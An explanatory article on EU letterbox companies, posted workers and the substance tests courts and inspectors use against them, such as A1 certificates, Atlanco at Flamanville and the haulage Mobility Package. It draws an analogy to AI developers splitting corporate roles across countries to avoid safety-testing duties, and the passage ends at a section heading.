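# How AI Developers Might Use Corporate Structure to Avoid National Safety Rules

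## Letterbox companies, posted workers and the parts of an AI developer

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. Companies do it with tax and banking rules and, in the European Union, with labour law. Some firms register a company in a country with low wages and low social contributions, make that company the formal employer of their drivers, builders or meat cutters, and keep the work in a richer country with stricter rules. Trade unions first noticed the practice in international road haulage in the 1990s, according to a 2020 policy brief by Katrin McGauran for ETUI, the European Trade Union Institute.

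An AI developer, meaning a firm that builds models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, could try something similar with safety rules. If a country requires tests before a powerful model goes on sale, the developer could transfer the model to a sister company abroad and argue that nobody within the country's reach now has a duty to test it. Whether the argument would work depends on how the country wrote its rules, and some thirty years of European labour law offer evidence about which wordings withstand such arguments.

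### What counts as a letterbox company

A letterbox company is registered in a country where it does little or no real business, so that it comes under that country's rules. People also call it a mailbox, brass-plate or shell company. A company's home state is the country where it is established, and the host state is the country where the work takes place or customers use the product.

EU law has no agreed definition of a letterbox company. Hastings and Cremers (2017), in *Developing an Approach for Tackling Letterbox Companies*, reported on a seminar of national ministries, labour inspectorates and tax authorities. They found that most member states had no legal or working definition of a letterbox company and no legal definition of a "genuine" company. They relied instead on a tax glossary from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The glossary's definition covers a company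 that has met only "the bare essentials" of organisation and registration in one country while its commercial activities go on in another. The European Labour Authority, the EU agency that supports cross-border labour inspections, uses nearly the same wording in its glossary entry *Letterbox companies* and gives book-keeping and administration as examples of the bare essentials. The agency cautions in its *Glossary of terms* that the entries "are not official definitions".

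Other definitions add a motive. Mijke Houwerzijl, a labour lawyer at Tilburg, wrote the opening part of *A Hunters Game* (2016), a study for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). She defines a letterbox company as one with its domicile in one member state and its substantial activities in others "for purposes of circumventing or evading applicable legal obligations". An inspector using the OECD wording only has to look at offices, staff and turnover, but Houwerzijl's definition also requires evidence of intent, and few firms put their intent in writing.

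Without a definition of letterbox companies, there is little data on how many exist. In the survey that Hastings and Cremers used, only five member states had indicators for letterbox activity, and only two tried to estimate how much of it was unlawful.

Many letterbox companies are legal. A company that meets a member state's registration requirements legally exists there, and in countries that follow the "incorporation" theory of company law, the law of the place of registration governs it wherever it trades. Countries that follow the "real seat" theory look instead to the place of central administration and substantial activity, and expect a company to have its headquarters where it is registered. The incorporation theory suits letterbox companies because it requires only an address. Letterbox companies can also be domestic. McGauran describes employers who use a network of domestic ones,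 each hiring workers for six months or less, so that workers don't build up entitlements and the company that owes them wages has disappeared by the time they file a claim.

### Posting, and why EU law allows it

Posting means sending an employee to work temporarily in another EU country while the employer stays established at home. Bruegel's *EU posted workers* (2017) gives the example of a Danish construction company that has a contract for an office block in Vienna and sends a crew to build it, remaining their employer throughout.

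The European Union's rules on this are in the Posted Workers Directive, *Directive 96/71/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), which defines a posted worker as someone who works "for a limited period" in a country other than the one where he normally works. It covers firms that send workers to carry out a service contract under the firm's own direction (as in the Vienna case), firms that send workers to another company in the same group, and temporary work agencies that hire workers out to a client. In each case, the sending firm must have an employment relationship with the worker throughout the posting.

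Two rights in the EU treaties make the arrangement possible. Freedom of establishment allows a person to set up a company in one member state and do business in another through the same legal entity. Freedom to provide services allows a firm to serve customers in a member state where it has no place of business. When the Danish crew goes to Vienna, EU law treats the trip as the employer's use of its freedom to provide services, not as the workers' use of their own freedom to move. A Dane who takes a job with an Austrian builder comes under Austrian labour law like any other employee there, while one posted to Austria by a Danish builder remains subject to much of Danish law.

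Two layers of rules determine which country's employment law protects a posted worker. The lower layer is the Rome I Regulation, which settles whose law governs a contract with links to several countries. For employment, it starts from the place where the employee habitually works, and a temporary stint elsewhere does not change that place. On its own, Rome I would keep the whole Vienna crew under Danish law, apart from any rules that Austria treats as overriding. The upper layer is the Directive. Whatever law governs the contract, the host state must guarantee posted workers its own rules on a list of core matters, including working hours, paid leave, pay, and health and safety. The European Union called these a "hard core" of protective rules in the preamble, and enlarged the list in 2018. Where home-state law is better for the worker, it still applies, according to the European Commission's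 *Posted workers* guidance.

A separate regulation covers social security. Contributions for a posted worker continue in the home state for a limited time, and an A1 certificate shows which country's system covers the worker.

The Directive's design was a compromise. Houwerzijl recalls that when it was first drafted in 1991, policymakers in high-wage countries feared an influx of cheaper labour, and the core of host-state rules was partly meant to reassure them. Hastings and Cremers explain that the design assumes the sending firm has substantial activities at home, and the worker has a real attachment to that firm and a habitual workplace there. If neither assumption is true, businesses can use exceptions meant for short trips to staff themselves permanently.

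Most posting of workers is ordinary business, and nobody has a firm figure for how many people it involves. National declaration systems recorded about 1.5 million posted workers and 4 million postings in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *In 2023, four main receiving Member States of posted workers*, but the European Commission's *Posting of workers* (2025) warns that these figures cover only the postings that firms reported. The European Labour Authority's *Posting of workers* estimates 3.6 million postings and 2.6 million workers. Authorities also issued 5.6 million A1 certificates in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries issued slightly more portable documents for postings in 2024*, but some of those go to people who regularly work in several countries and are not posted.

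### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

A firm avoids a rule lawfully when it arranges its affairs so that the rule really does not apply, and evades the rule when it hides or misstates the facts that make the rule apply.

Centros is the standard example of a letterbox company. Its owners registered it in the United Kingdom and ran the business in Denmark. Danish law required a minimum capital of 200,000 kroner, while British law required £1. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled in the company's favour, although the owners had registered it in the United Kingdom only to avoid the Danish requirement. The Court ruled the same way in 2017 in Polbud, a case about a company that wanted to move its registration to another country.

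In one case of evasion, haulage firms in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg received an offer in 2011 to transfer their drivers to intermediary companies in Cyprus and Liechtenstein. The hauliers would become "clients" of the intermediary and pay its invoices. The drivers got Cypriot contracts but never went to Cyprus and kept working for the same bosses. In 2015 a Dutch court held that the Cypriot company, which belonged to a Dutch businessman, was not the drivers' employer. Hastings and Cremers report that the ruling was upheld on appeal the following year.

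A wide grey area lies between these two. In the Cadbury Schweppes tax case of 2006, the Court accepted that a member state may restrict freedom of establishment to stop "wholly artificial arrangements" aimed at escaping its law. That phrase has not narrowed the grey area much, since it leaves open how little real activity a company must have to count as wholly artificial. McGauran complains that judges have no criteria to work with, and she reads the case law as giving market freedoms more weight than workers' rights.

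Centros can be read more charitably. The Court noted that the Danish rule in that case governed the formation of companies, and such rules naturally depend on where a company is formed. Rules about how a business treats its workers depend on something else, so a firm that is free to choose where it registers need not be free to choose its labour code. The problem arises when a firm uses its choice of registration to change who counts as the employer. McGauran's example is the Dutch haulier Vos Transport. Investigators from a trade union foundation, who had a stake in the outcome, found that drivers employed by Vos's Romanian and Lithuanian subsidiaries made half of its journeys. When unionists visited the addresses of two Romanian subsidiaries, they found a private house at one and no building at the other. Still, the subsidiaries were properly registered and had real drivers under contract,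 so the case depends on how much business a company must do at home before its home state's rules can follow its workers abroad.

That is partly a matter of company law, which labour authorities do not control. Cremers (2026), in *The European Labour Authority*, a paper for the European Parliament's employment committee, argued that some necessary improvements can only be made outside the agency's mandate, in areas such as freedom of establishment and company law. The Commission's Fair Labour Mobility package followed in September 2026. EUbusiness' *EU pushes simpler rules, effective enforcement for fair labour mobility* (2026) lists its five legislative proposals, which deal with social security documents, qualifications and the Labour Authority's powers, but not company law.

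### An AI developer as a group of companies

An AI developer that looks like one firm with one brand may well legally be a group of affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or share the same controller. Four roles matter for safety rules.

The parent owns the others, raises the money and makes the major decisions. The training entity builds the model by running enormous amounts of data through a program for weeks or months, adjusting the program's internal numbers (the "weights") until they produce useful output. The result is a file. The hosting entity runs that file on servers, often rented from a cloud company, to answer requests. The deployment entity offers the model to users through an app or a programming interface, collects their payments and is named as the other party in the terms of service.

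One company can do all of this, or a group can put each role in a different country. There are ordinary reasons to split the roles, such as tax, data protection law or the wish to have a local company that can sign contracts. A split on its own is no evidence that anyone is avoiding a safety rule, just as a Romanian subsidiary is no evidence of wage fraud. But it does let the group choose which company, in which country, bears a given duty. The group can easily change that choice, because it can copy the weights from one country to another in hours and rewrite the licence between two affiliates whenever it likes.

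"Safety rules" here means duties to assess, report and reduce serious risks from powerful models. Assessing covers testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or could act outside its operators' control. Reporting means giving regulators the results and telling them about serious incidents. Reducing the risk may involve building in safeguards, protecting the weights from theft or holding back a release. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties. The term doesn't cover rules on copyright, privacy or consumer contracts.

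### Which fact ties a firm to a country

Any national rule that applies to cross-border business has to rest on some fact that links the business to the country, which lawyers who deal with conflicts between legal systems call a connecting factor. In Centros it was the place of registration. In Rome I it is normally the habitual place of work, and in the core of the Posted Workers Directive it is the place where the work is actually being done. The question for any rule, in labour or in AI, is therefore which fact ties a firm to the country's rules, and whether the firm can change that fact without moving its business.

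A firm can easily change where it is registered. The ETUC study notes that setting up or winding up a letterbox company takes a matter of hours. Changing the formal employer is almost as easy and takes only a new contract, as the Cypriot intermediaries showed. But the site of an office block in Vienna is fixed, and anyone who wants to be paid for building it must have people there. A rule that attaches to the site will therefore apply to them wherever the company is registered and whoever the formal employer is.

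An AI group can move some parts of its business between countries more easily than others. It can change where an affiliate is registered as cheaply as a haulier can. It can also move training, though that takes a data centre with a great deal of electricity, and a model trained in one country works just as well when sold in another. Users are harder to move, because a developer that wants revenue from French customers has to offer the model to people in France.

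The table sets the two fields side by side.

| Role | In a posting | In an AI group | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | The driver or builder who does the job | The model | Labour law protects the worker; safety rules protect the public from the model |
| Employer on paper | The company that signs the employment contract | The affiliate that holds, hosts or offers the model | Several affiliates may each hold part of the role |
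| Firm behind the paper | The haulier or builder that directs the work and bears its cost | The parent | The parent may appear on paper only as a shareholder or licensor |
| Work site | The building site, road or abattoir | The country where people use the model | The servers may stand in a third country |
| Client | The business that orders the work | The business or person who uses the model | A building has one client, while a popular model may have millions of users |

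The first row has the largest practical consequences. A posted driver knows what he earned, where he slept and who gave him orders, and he has a reason to complain. Much of what inspectors learn about letterbox companies starts with workers like him. By contrast, the people an AI safety rule protects usually don't know which affiliate trained the model they are using or whether anyone tested it, so a regulator has to get that information from the company or its staff.

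## How the labour schemes worked

A firm can complete most of a letterbox posting from a desk. It usually goes in this order.

1. Someone registers a company in a member state with lower wages or social contributions. They can also buy one. Cremers, in *Economic freedoms and labour standards in the European Union*, a 2016 journal article, describes an industry that sells ready-made companies whose only purpose is to get round national rules. At a single address in Slovakia, apparently an apartment building, De Wispelaere, De Smedt and Pacolet (2022), in *Posted workers in the European Union*, counted more than 4,200 companies.
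2. The company signs employment contracts with workers, who may live in another country and never visit the one where their employer has its address.
3. The company applies to the social security institution there for A1 certificates. The institution should check that the company has substantial activities in the country, beyond managing itself, and that each posting will last no more than 24 months.
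4. The workers travel to a client in a richer country. The client pays an invoice for a service and no wages, even if all it has bought is labour.
5. When inspectors start asking questions, the company closes, changes its name or stops answering. The inspectors then have to ask the home state for information, and Cremers writes that by the time a reply comes, the employer and the workers have often disappeared.

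Real companies post workers in much the same way, apart from the last step. The certificate in step 3 makes it hard for the host state to tell the schemes from real postings.

### Why the A1 certificate mattered so much

The social security institution in the home state decides whether a worker counts as posted. Once it has issued an A1 certificate (called E101 until 2010), the host state's authorities and courts must accept that the worker belongs to the home state's system.

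In the 2017 A-Rosa case, the EU Court of Justice held that the certificate binds a host-state court even if that court finds that the worker's situation plainly doesn't meet the conditions for one. The host state could ask the home state to withdraw the certificate, but it could not collect contributions itself until that happened, apart from a narrow exception for fraud.

This rule prevents two countries from both charging contributions on the same worker for the same month. But it leaves the checking to the state that collects contributions on every worker it certifies. De Wispelaere and colleagues report that institutions do not always check the conditions before issuing a certificate. In Poland, which posts more workers than almost any other member state, the institution turned down between 0.5% and 1% of applications. Each year the issuing states also withdraw between 0.5% and 1% of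 the certificates for workers posted to Belgium, even though Belgium pursued almost 1,600 cases between June 2015 and the start of 2021.

Slovenia, a home state, tightened its checks in 2018 with a law that added conditions, such as having no unpaid taxes. By 2020 the authorities were rejecting 10% of applications for ordinary posting certificates. The number issued fell sharply, and many employers began applying for a different certificate, meant for people who regularly work in several countries, which the new law did not cover. The authorities noticed, and rejected 19% of those applications in both 2019 and 2020.

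In May 2020 the EU Court ruled that the certificate binds the host state only on social security and has no effect on national rules about pay and working conditions. KPMG's *European Union* (2020) called the result "hardly surprising", but companies had argued in the French courts that a valid certificate protected them from prosecution for undeclared work, and the case that settled the point had taken years.

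### Atlanco at Flamanville

In that case, the French builder Bouygues had won contracts for a new nuclear reactor at Flamanville, on the Normandy coast. Bouygues and two partners subcontracted the work to a group of firms that included Welbond, and that group brought in a temporary work agency called Atlanco Limited.

The criminal chamber of France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2021), recorded how the agency worked. The parent company, which had its seat in Ireland, recruited Polish workers through Atlanco Limited, a Cypriot subsidiary with an office in Poland. The workers signed contracts written in Greek. Two Dublin-based employees of the subsidiary arranged the supply of workers in France. The appeal court found that the business had no activity in Ireland, Cyprus or Poland. Bouygues disputed this, saying that Atlanco had a registered office in Cyprus, that two of its three directors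 lived there, and that it managed its staff from there. Some letterbox companies can show that much substance, which is one reason judges find such cases difficult.

The scheme came to light through a complaint about foreign workers' housing and a strike by Polish agency staff over missing or inadequate accident cover. It then emerged that more than a hundred workplace accidents had gone unreported. In July 2011, according to Enerzine, French Socialist members of the European Parliament said that the Polish workers had had no social cover at all, even though contributions had been deducted from their pay.

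Bouygues and Welbond had asked Atlanco for the workers' certificates but received only some of them. Both kept the workers on anyway, and Bouygues did so from 10 May to 27 June 2011, after objections about the certificates. On 5 July the French liaison office for social security asked Cyprus to withdraw the certificates, and Cyprus cancelled them all retroactively.

Once the certificates no longer applied, the remaining legal questions were fairly simple. In Cour de cassation (2020), the court's social chamber held that only French law could apply, because the men had worked in France. It upheld an order making Bouygues jointly liable for compensation to sixteen Polish workers. Atlanco did not appear at the appeal. In the criminal case, the courts fined Bouygues €29,950 and Welbond €15,000, and convicted Atlanco in its absence. The appeal judges called the original fines moderate and kept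 them close to that level, partly because of "a certain passivity" on the part of the French authorities. The last ruling came in January 2021, nearly ten years after the workers had left the site.

Atlanco stayed in business after 2011. Under the name Atlanco Rimec, it supplied workers to more than fifty construction projects in the Netherlands over seven years, according to DutchNews' *Irish employment agency again accused of exploiting workers* (2015). The television programme Zembla found pay slips of Portuguese workers who worked up to 60 hours a week and paid almost €1,000 a month for housing and transport, which left them below the minimum wage. The builder Dura Vermeer said it had cancelled its contract because the agency did not answer questions. It then took workers from a company called Oradeo. Union sources told Zembla that Oradeo was Atlanco Rimec under another name, but Dura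 Vermeer said its own research showed otherwise.

### Where the savings come from

Welbond told the French courts that it had saved nothing, because Atlanco charged more than French agencies. The judges thought the French firms had mainly wanted a lot of skilled workers quickly for a project that was running very late. If Welbond was right about the price, any saving went to Atlanco.

A table in DG Trésor's *Social competition from posted workers in France* (2016), a paper by French Treasury economists, helps show how large that saving could be. It compares the monthly cost of a worker on the French minimum wage with that of workers lawfully posted from four countries, using wages and contribution rates from January 2015. The first two columns below give the Treasury's figures for a local worker and a worker posted from Portugal. The third illustrates a case in which a letterbox company in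 Portugal uses the same paperwork but takes back €500 a month for a bed and transport, about half of what Zembla reported.

| Monthly cost, 35-hour week | French hire | Lawful posting from Portugal | Letterbox posting (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay due under French law | €1,458 | €1,458 | €1,458 |
| Travel, housing and food | none | €100 | €100 |
| Employer's social contributions | €223 | €140 | €140 |
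| Taken back from the worker | none | none | −€500 |
| Total (may be €1 out from rounding) | €1,681 | €1,697 | €1,197 |

Employer contributions were 24% in Portugal but only 15% on the minimum wage in France, where the government cuts contributions on low pay. The Portuguese firm still paid less in contributions because it paid the Portuguese minimum wage of €589 as salary and the rest as a posting allowance, and Portugal charged contributions only on the salary. This saved €83 a month, which was less than the €100 for travel, housing and food.

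The lawful posting costs slightly more than the French hire. The letterbox posting saves €484 a month, all of it from underpaying the worker. Unpaid hours can save the employer even more. Someone who works 50 hours a week but is paid for 35 works about 65 free hours a month, worth some €625 at the French minimum rate before any overtime premium. The company saves another €140 if it also keeps what it owes to Portugal.

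The results for the other three countries were similar. A lawful posting from Spain or Poland cost more than a French hire. Only a posting from Romania was cheaper, by €62, and Romania's tax authority had accused local agencies of fraud for declaring low wages and topping them up with large allowances. The comparison also leaves out a French tax credit worth 6% of pay, which employers of posted workers could not claim.

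These figures apply to minimum-wage work in one country with unusually large relief on low pay. The French relief shrinks as pay rises, so the contribution saving is larger for better-paid workers. Eurofound (2017), an EU research agency, thought that differences in contribution rates could lead firms in labour-intensive sectors such as construction to use posted workers. An impact study for the European Commission estimated that construction workers posted from Poland, Romania and Portugal had a labour cost advantage of roughly 20–30%. But DG Trésor points out that the study assumed posted workers earned the minimum in the collective agreement while French workers earned the average wage. Much of the gap is therefore a difference in wages. The study also left out travel and housing costs.

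For low-paid work, then, a letterbox company is useful because it puts the payroll and the employer in another country, where the host state's inspectors have trouble checking them. Lower contributions cannot be the main reason to use one. Wage theft would be possible without the company, but easier to detect.

### The main variants

Agencies like Atlanco supply workers to clients who direct them on site. Cremers points out that the posting rules were never meant to create a cross-border recruitment industry. Some agencies post workers to the country where those workers already live. More than one in ten workers posted to France are French, mostly sent by agencies in Luxembourg. Of these French workers, 80% live in France but only 23% pay social contributions there.

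Construction firms more often use chains of subcontractors, in which each firm passes part of the job to the next. DG Trésor found that these chains can make a posted worker's legal employer very hard to identify. The firm at the bottom doesn't have to be an empty shell. Elco, a Romanian subcontractor at the Flamanville reactor site, said that it had done substantial building work in Romania for more than ten years. But by 2011 it earned only 2% of its turnover in Romania and 60% in France, and it had hired most of its workers a few days before they left for the site. The French courts held that it could not rely on the posting rules and fined it €60,000. The European Labour Authority reported a joint inspection of 27 building sites in which officials from several countries checked 128 companies and suspected breaches including letterbox companies, underpayment and false self-employment.

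Road haulage suits letterbox companies because drivers have no fixed workplace. When Dutch hauliers moved their drivers' employment to the Cypriot intermediary AFMB, the journeys did not have to change. EU law requires a transport company to have a real base with facilities for its vehicles. Even so, De Wispelaere and colleagues found 32 foreign-owned transport companies at the same Slovak address as the 4,200 firms. A Commission study that DG Trésor cites found that posted workers earned up to 50% less than local workers in some sectors, with road transport as the main example.

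In the last variant the workers come from outside the EU. An employer in one member state hires them and posts them to another, where they need no local employer. Terra Fecundis, a Spanish company, sent mostly Ecuadorian workers to farms in southern France. A Marseille court convicted it in July 2021, and an appeal court later confirmed the conviction and fined the company, by then renamed Work for all, €500,000, according to Agra's *Travail détaché : Terra Fecundis une nouvelle fois condamnée en appel*. *From Morocco and Tunisia to Belgium via Italy* (Cillo, 2020) traced a similar route for North African building workers. Workers from outside the EU are in the weakest position, because their permission to work may depend on the employer they would have to complain about. Belgian inspectors found some who earned €2 or €3 an hour.

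### How much posting breaks the rules

The latest total for A1 certificates is 5.6 million, for 2024, but the latest breakdown for construction covers 2021. The European Labour Authority's *Construction sector* (2023) gives about 833,000 certificates for that year, around a quarter of the total.

Nobody knows what share of postings break the rules. De Wispelaere and colleagues collected the results of national inspections, and the rates vary enormously.

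| Country | Year | Result of checks on posting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2020 | Breach in more than half |
| Luxembourg | 2021 | Order to comply in 65% |
| Poland | 2020 | Breach in 63% |
| Netherlands | 2020 | Breach in 25% (27 of 107) |
| Spain | 2018–2020 | Breach in about 20% |
| France | 2017 | 1,034 fines from 11,579 checks, or about 9% |

None of these rates can be applied to all postings. Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, which pushes the rates up. The countries also count different things. The French figure covers only fines, and most of the Polish inspections looked at workers leaving Poland. The breaches range from late or missing paperwork to serious underpayment. Inspections are also few. In Spain, only 0.3% of labour inspections between 2018 and 2020 dealt with incoming posted workers. The figures exclude firms that had already disappeared.

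Only one estimate, from Austria, is meant to cover all posted workers and not just those at firms that inspectors visited. It puts the share of people posted to Austria in 2019 who were underpaid at between 0.9% and 10%. Austrian inspectors who checked construction firms suspected 38% of the posting companies of underpayment, compared with 0.9% of the Austrian firms. That is a big difference, even if inspectors chose the foreign firms more carefully. The 0.9% to 10% range is probably the best guide to how common underpayment is, but it covers one country with fairly active enforcement.

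There is no comparable estimate for letterbox companies. The closest substitute is a count of companies that do very little business at home. In Slovenia, 2,558 construction companies earn at least three quarters of their income abroad, and 1,267 of them earn all of it there. Some of these will be letterbox companies and others ordinary builders from a small country with a rich neighbour, and their accounts alone don't show which are which.

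## Tests of whether a company is real

Authorities can respond to letterbox companies with a substance test, a legal check of what a company does in its home state. If it does too little there, they stop treating its workers as posted, and the home state's rules no longer apply to those workers abroad. EU law contains several substance tests, and different officials apply them.

### The factors in the Enforcement Directive

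Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/67/EU* (2014), known as the Enforcement Directive, requires authorities to decide whether a company "genuinely performs substantial activities" in its home country, beyond managing and administering itself, and lists factors they may consider. The Posted Workers Directive of 1996 gave inspectors no such list. The left-hand column below gives the factors, and the right-hand column is a rough judgement of the least a letterbox company could do to satisfy each one.

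| Factor in Article 4 | Cheapest way to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Registered office, administration, office space, taxes and social contributions, any professional licence or chamber membership | A rented room, an accountant and some small payments |
| Where the company recruits its posted workers and sends them from | A local recruiter |
| Which country's law governs its contracts with workers and clients | A clause in each contract |
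| Where it does its substantial business and employs administrative staff | A clerk covers the staff, but the business needs customers |
| Number of contracts performed, or size of turnover, at home | A few local jobs, or many if the company earns a lot abroad |

A second list concerns the worker. Inspectors can ask whether the job abroad has an end date, whether the worker will return to work in the home state afterwards, who pays for travel and lodging, and whether another posted worker held the same job before.

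No single factor is decisive, and a company that fails one or more may still be posting workers lawfully. This protects genuine firms that are new, or small and near a border, which could fail several. But a company with a room, a clerk and contracts under home-state law can also offer some evidence on most of the factors, and an inspector who thinks it is a sham has to defend an overall judgement. The directive's preamble calls for the same facts to lead to the same result in every country, but each authority weighs the factors itself.

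Turnover is the hardest factor to fake. The European Commission's 2013 guidance on social security, which De Wispelaere and colleagues quote, treats about 25% of turnover at home as a possible sign of a real business and recommends a closer look at anything lower. To reach 25%, a builder earning €9 million abroad needs €3 million of work at home. Article 4 is looser because it refers to the number of contracts "and/or" turnover. A company with three large sites abroad and ten small repair jobs at home can say that it performs most of its contracts at home. A group might also create home turnover by having one affiliate invoice another.

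Authorities also have to consider "a wider timeframe" than the posting itself. That helps a firm like Elco, the Romanian subcontractor at Flamanville, which could point to its earlier building work in Romania even though it earned almost nothing there by 2011. It also helps a company that once did real building work but now only sends out workers.

Article 4 does not specify what happens if a posting is not genuine. The preamble refers authorities to Rome I, so Austrian law would protect someone who has only ever worked in Vienna for his employer.

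### "Substantial activities" and the A1 certificate

Social security law has a similar condition. Before the home state's institution issues an A1 certificate, it checks that the employer ordinarily performs substantial activities in that state, "other than purely internal management activities". The certificate binds the host state, so even if an inspector there concludes under Article 4 that a company is a letterbox, the host state still cannot collect contributions.

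The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-784/19* (2021) summarises a dispute over this condition that began in Bulgaria. Team Power Europe, a temporary work agency, hired a Bulgarian in 2018 and placed him with a German company for about two months. The revenue service in Varna refused him a certificate because it considered that the agency had no substantial activity in Bulgaria and had not kept up a direct relationship with him. The agency sued, and the Varna court asked the Court of Justice what counts as substantial activity for a temporary work agency.

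The judges accepted that choosing and recruiting workers is more than internal management. But because an agency earns money only when it assigns those workers to clients, they held that it must carry out a significant part of its assignments for clients established and operating in its home state. They read the option of paying contributions at home narrowly because it is an exception to the rule that people belong to the social security system of the country where they work. They also warned that a looser reading would encourage agencies to go "forum shopping" for the most favourable social security law.

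The ruling went against the opinion of the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide. EFBWW (2021), the European federation of building workers' unions, had warned that following that opinion would encourage letterbox agencies.

This test is much stricter than Article 4 because it looks at the activity that brings in the money. An agency whose clients are all in Germany fails it, even with an office full of recruiters in Varna. To pass, the agency needs Bulgarian clients, who will pay Bulgarian prices for temporary staff. But the judges did not say what percentage counts as "significant". Their reasoning is also about agencies, so a company that supplies the same workers under a building subcontract can argue that the general test applies to it.

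People who regularly work in several countries come under a different rule, which many Slovenian employers turned to after 2018. This rule often depends on where the employer has its registered office or place of business. Pape (2026) explains in *Reforming EU social security coordination*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that under a reform agreed in April 2026 the relevant place is where the company takes its key decisions. The signs used to identify that place include turnover and where the company holds its general meetings. Parliament wanted these signs in the articles of the law but settled for the preamble, which is not binding by itself. A company can also move its meetings easily, for example by flying its directors to Cyprus twice a year.

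The same reform also requires workers to spend a minimum period in the home state's system before a posting, according to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). This should make it harder to hire people and send them abroad within days, as Elco did. The Council gave its final approval on 28 September 2026, according to Grant Thornton's *EU Social Security Reform*, and many of the provisions will apply only after about two years.

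### Offices, drivers and lorries

Road haulage has the most concrete test, because a haulier needs a licence and must have a real establishment to get one. In 2020 the EU tightened the conditions through a set of laws called the Mobility Package. A haulier must keep its main business documents at premises in the licensing state, run its administration and commercial work from there, and have vehicles registered in that state. The number of vehicles and drivers normally based there must be in proportion to the amount of transport it does, so on paper a large haulier cannot qualify with only a rented office.

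The package also required each lorry used for international transport to return to a base in the haulier's home state at least every eight weeks. According to *CJEU verdict on return of vehicle greenlights letterbox companies* (2024), a statement by the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), the aim was to make hauliers establish themselves where they do business. A Lithuanian company whose customers are all in the Netherlands and Belgium would have had to bring every lorry home six or seven times a year. At some point it would have been cheaper to open a real base near the customers.

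Lithuania, Bulgaria, Romania, Cyprus, Hungary, Malta and Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to strike down the return duty for lorries and several other duties. Opponents could cite the Commission's own assessment that the return duty would raise CO2 emissions by between 1.3% and 4.9%, reported in the news site L24's *Mandatory return of trucks must be lifted*. On 4 October 2024 the judges annulled the duty because Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to assess whether it was proportionate, according to the Court's *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024).

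ETF said the verdict "greenlights letterbox companies", while the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Major victory for Lithuania in EU Court case against the Mobility Package* (2024) welcomed the end of a "discriminative provision". Both descriptions go further than the ruling. The judges objected to the lack of evidence behind the duty, so the EU could reintroduce it after a proper assessment. They upheld the other rules that the seven countries had contested and rejected the complaint that the package discriminated against countries at the edge of the EU. They said any heavier burden on some hauliers arose because those hauliers had chosen to serve customers far from home.

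However, ETF is right that the package lost something important. The return duty cost a haulier more the further its work was from its base, and few other substance tests work that way. One surviving rule requires hauliers to organise drivers' work so that they can return to the base or go home every three or four weeks. This is a weaker tie to the base, because drivers can choose to go home and may choose where to rest.

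### Why company law pulls the other way

Labour and transport authorities apply these tests to companies that are valid under company law. One example was Centros, a British-registered company that did its business in Denmark. The Polbud ruling of 2017 went further. A Polish company wanted to move its registered office to Luxembourg and become a Luxembourg company, but the Polish registry would not strike it off without proof that it had been liquidated. The court held that freedom of establishment covers such a move even when the company's real business stays in the original country, and that Poland could not make liquidation a general condition.

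Under this case law, each country sets the requirements for companies to exist under its law. Luxembourg could require a company to have a real headquarters there, but Poland could not impose that requirement on Luxembourg's behalf. The country best placed to require real operations can therefore attract more registrations by having looser rules.

Hastings and Cremers contrast Centros with the 1988 Daily Mail case, in which the Court found that a British newspaper company had no right to move its central management to the Netherlands and remain a British company. They call the cases inconclusive on whether letterbox companies are lawful.

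Team Power Europe shows how a substance test can be compatible with Centros. The judges held that an agency working mainly abroad could not have home-state social security, which they called "an advantage" for firms that provide services abroad. They did not question the agency's right to exist in Bulgaria or do business in Germany. A country therefore has a better chance of defending a test that takes away one benefit than a rule that refuses to recognise the company at all.

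In December 2021 the European Commission proposed a general test for tax purposes, in a directive usually called Unshell. It covered companies whose income was mostly passive, such as interest and royalties, and mostly cross-border, and which had outsourced their management. These companies would have had to report whether they had their own premises, an active bank account in the EU, and either a qualified director or most of their staff living nearby. If a company lacked even one of these, tax authorities would have presumed it was a shell and withheld tax benefits unless it proved otherwise.

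EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, and in June 2025 the finance ministers dropped Unshell after more than three years of talks. One objection was that it overlapped with existing duties to report cross-border tax schemes. Unshell would have done little about the posting of workers, because an agency's income from supplying workers is not passive. A company could also have met its conditions with an office, a bank account and one local director.

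### What the tests have caught

Researchers have searched company databases for "red flags" that suggest a company is a letterbox company. De Wispelaere and colleagues used Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts and ownership, focusing on construction and road haulage companies with a majority owner or a subsidiary in another EU country. One red flag was earning more than 75% of revenue from exports, the reverse of the Commission's 25% guide. The other was sharing an address with many similar companies. The table gives their results for companies with a foreign EU owner.

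| | Construction | Road haulage |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a majority owner in another EU country | 17,041 | 6,821 |
| Companies whose export share is known | 761 | 297 |
| Of those, more than 75% of revenue from exports | 64 | 114 |
| Addresses shared by ten or more of the companies | 76 | 12 |
| Companies at those addresses | 1,170 | 188 |

Among companies whose export figures are known, more than a third of the hauliers passed the 75% mark, compared with 8% of the construction companies. But these figures are known for only about one company in 23, all from a handful of countries where companies report exports. Slovenia alone accounts for 65 of the 114 hauliers. Export revenue can include goods as well as services. A shared address may also have an innocent explanation. One Polish address with almost 700 companies appears to be a large office building.

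These numbers date from February 2022, when the new conditions in the 2020 haulage rules had only just taken effect, so they cannot show whether the rules worked. They do suggest that the earlier requirement of a "stable establishment" had not stopped hauliers from clustering at the same few addresses.

Refusals are a more direct measure, but they give only weak evidence that substance tests work. The Polish institution turned down 3,493 applications for A1 certificates in 2021, but only 1,020 of those because the applicant did not meet the conditions. Slovenia refused a far larger share in 2020, but mainly for unpaid taxes, missing tax returns, or a missing or blocked bank account, which an official can look up without judging whether a business is real. These checks reduced the tax debts of companies posting workers from Slovenia from €17 million in 2017 to €7.6 million in 2019, but some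 of those companies may still be letterboxes that now pay their taxes. De Wispelaere and colleagues also note that others might see it as legally problematic for a country to add its own conditions.

### Who does the checking

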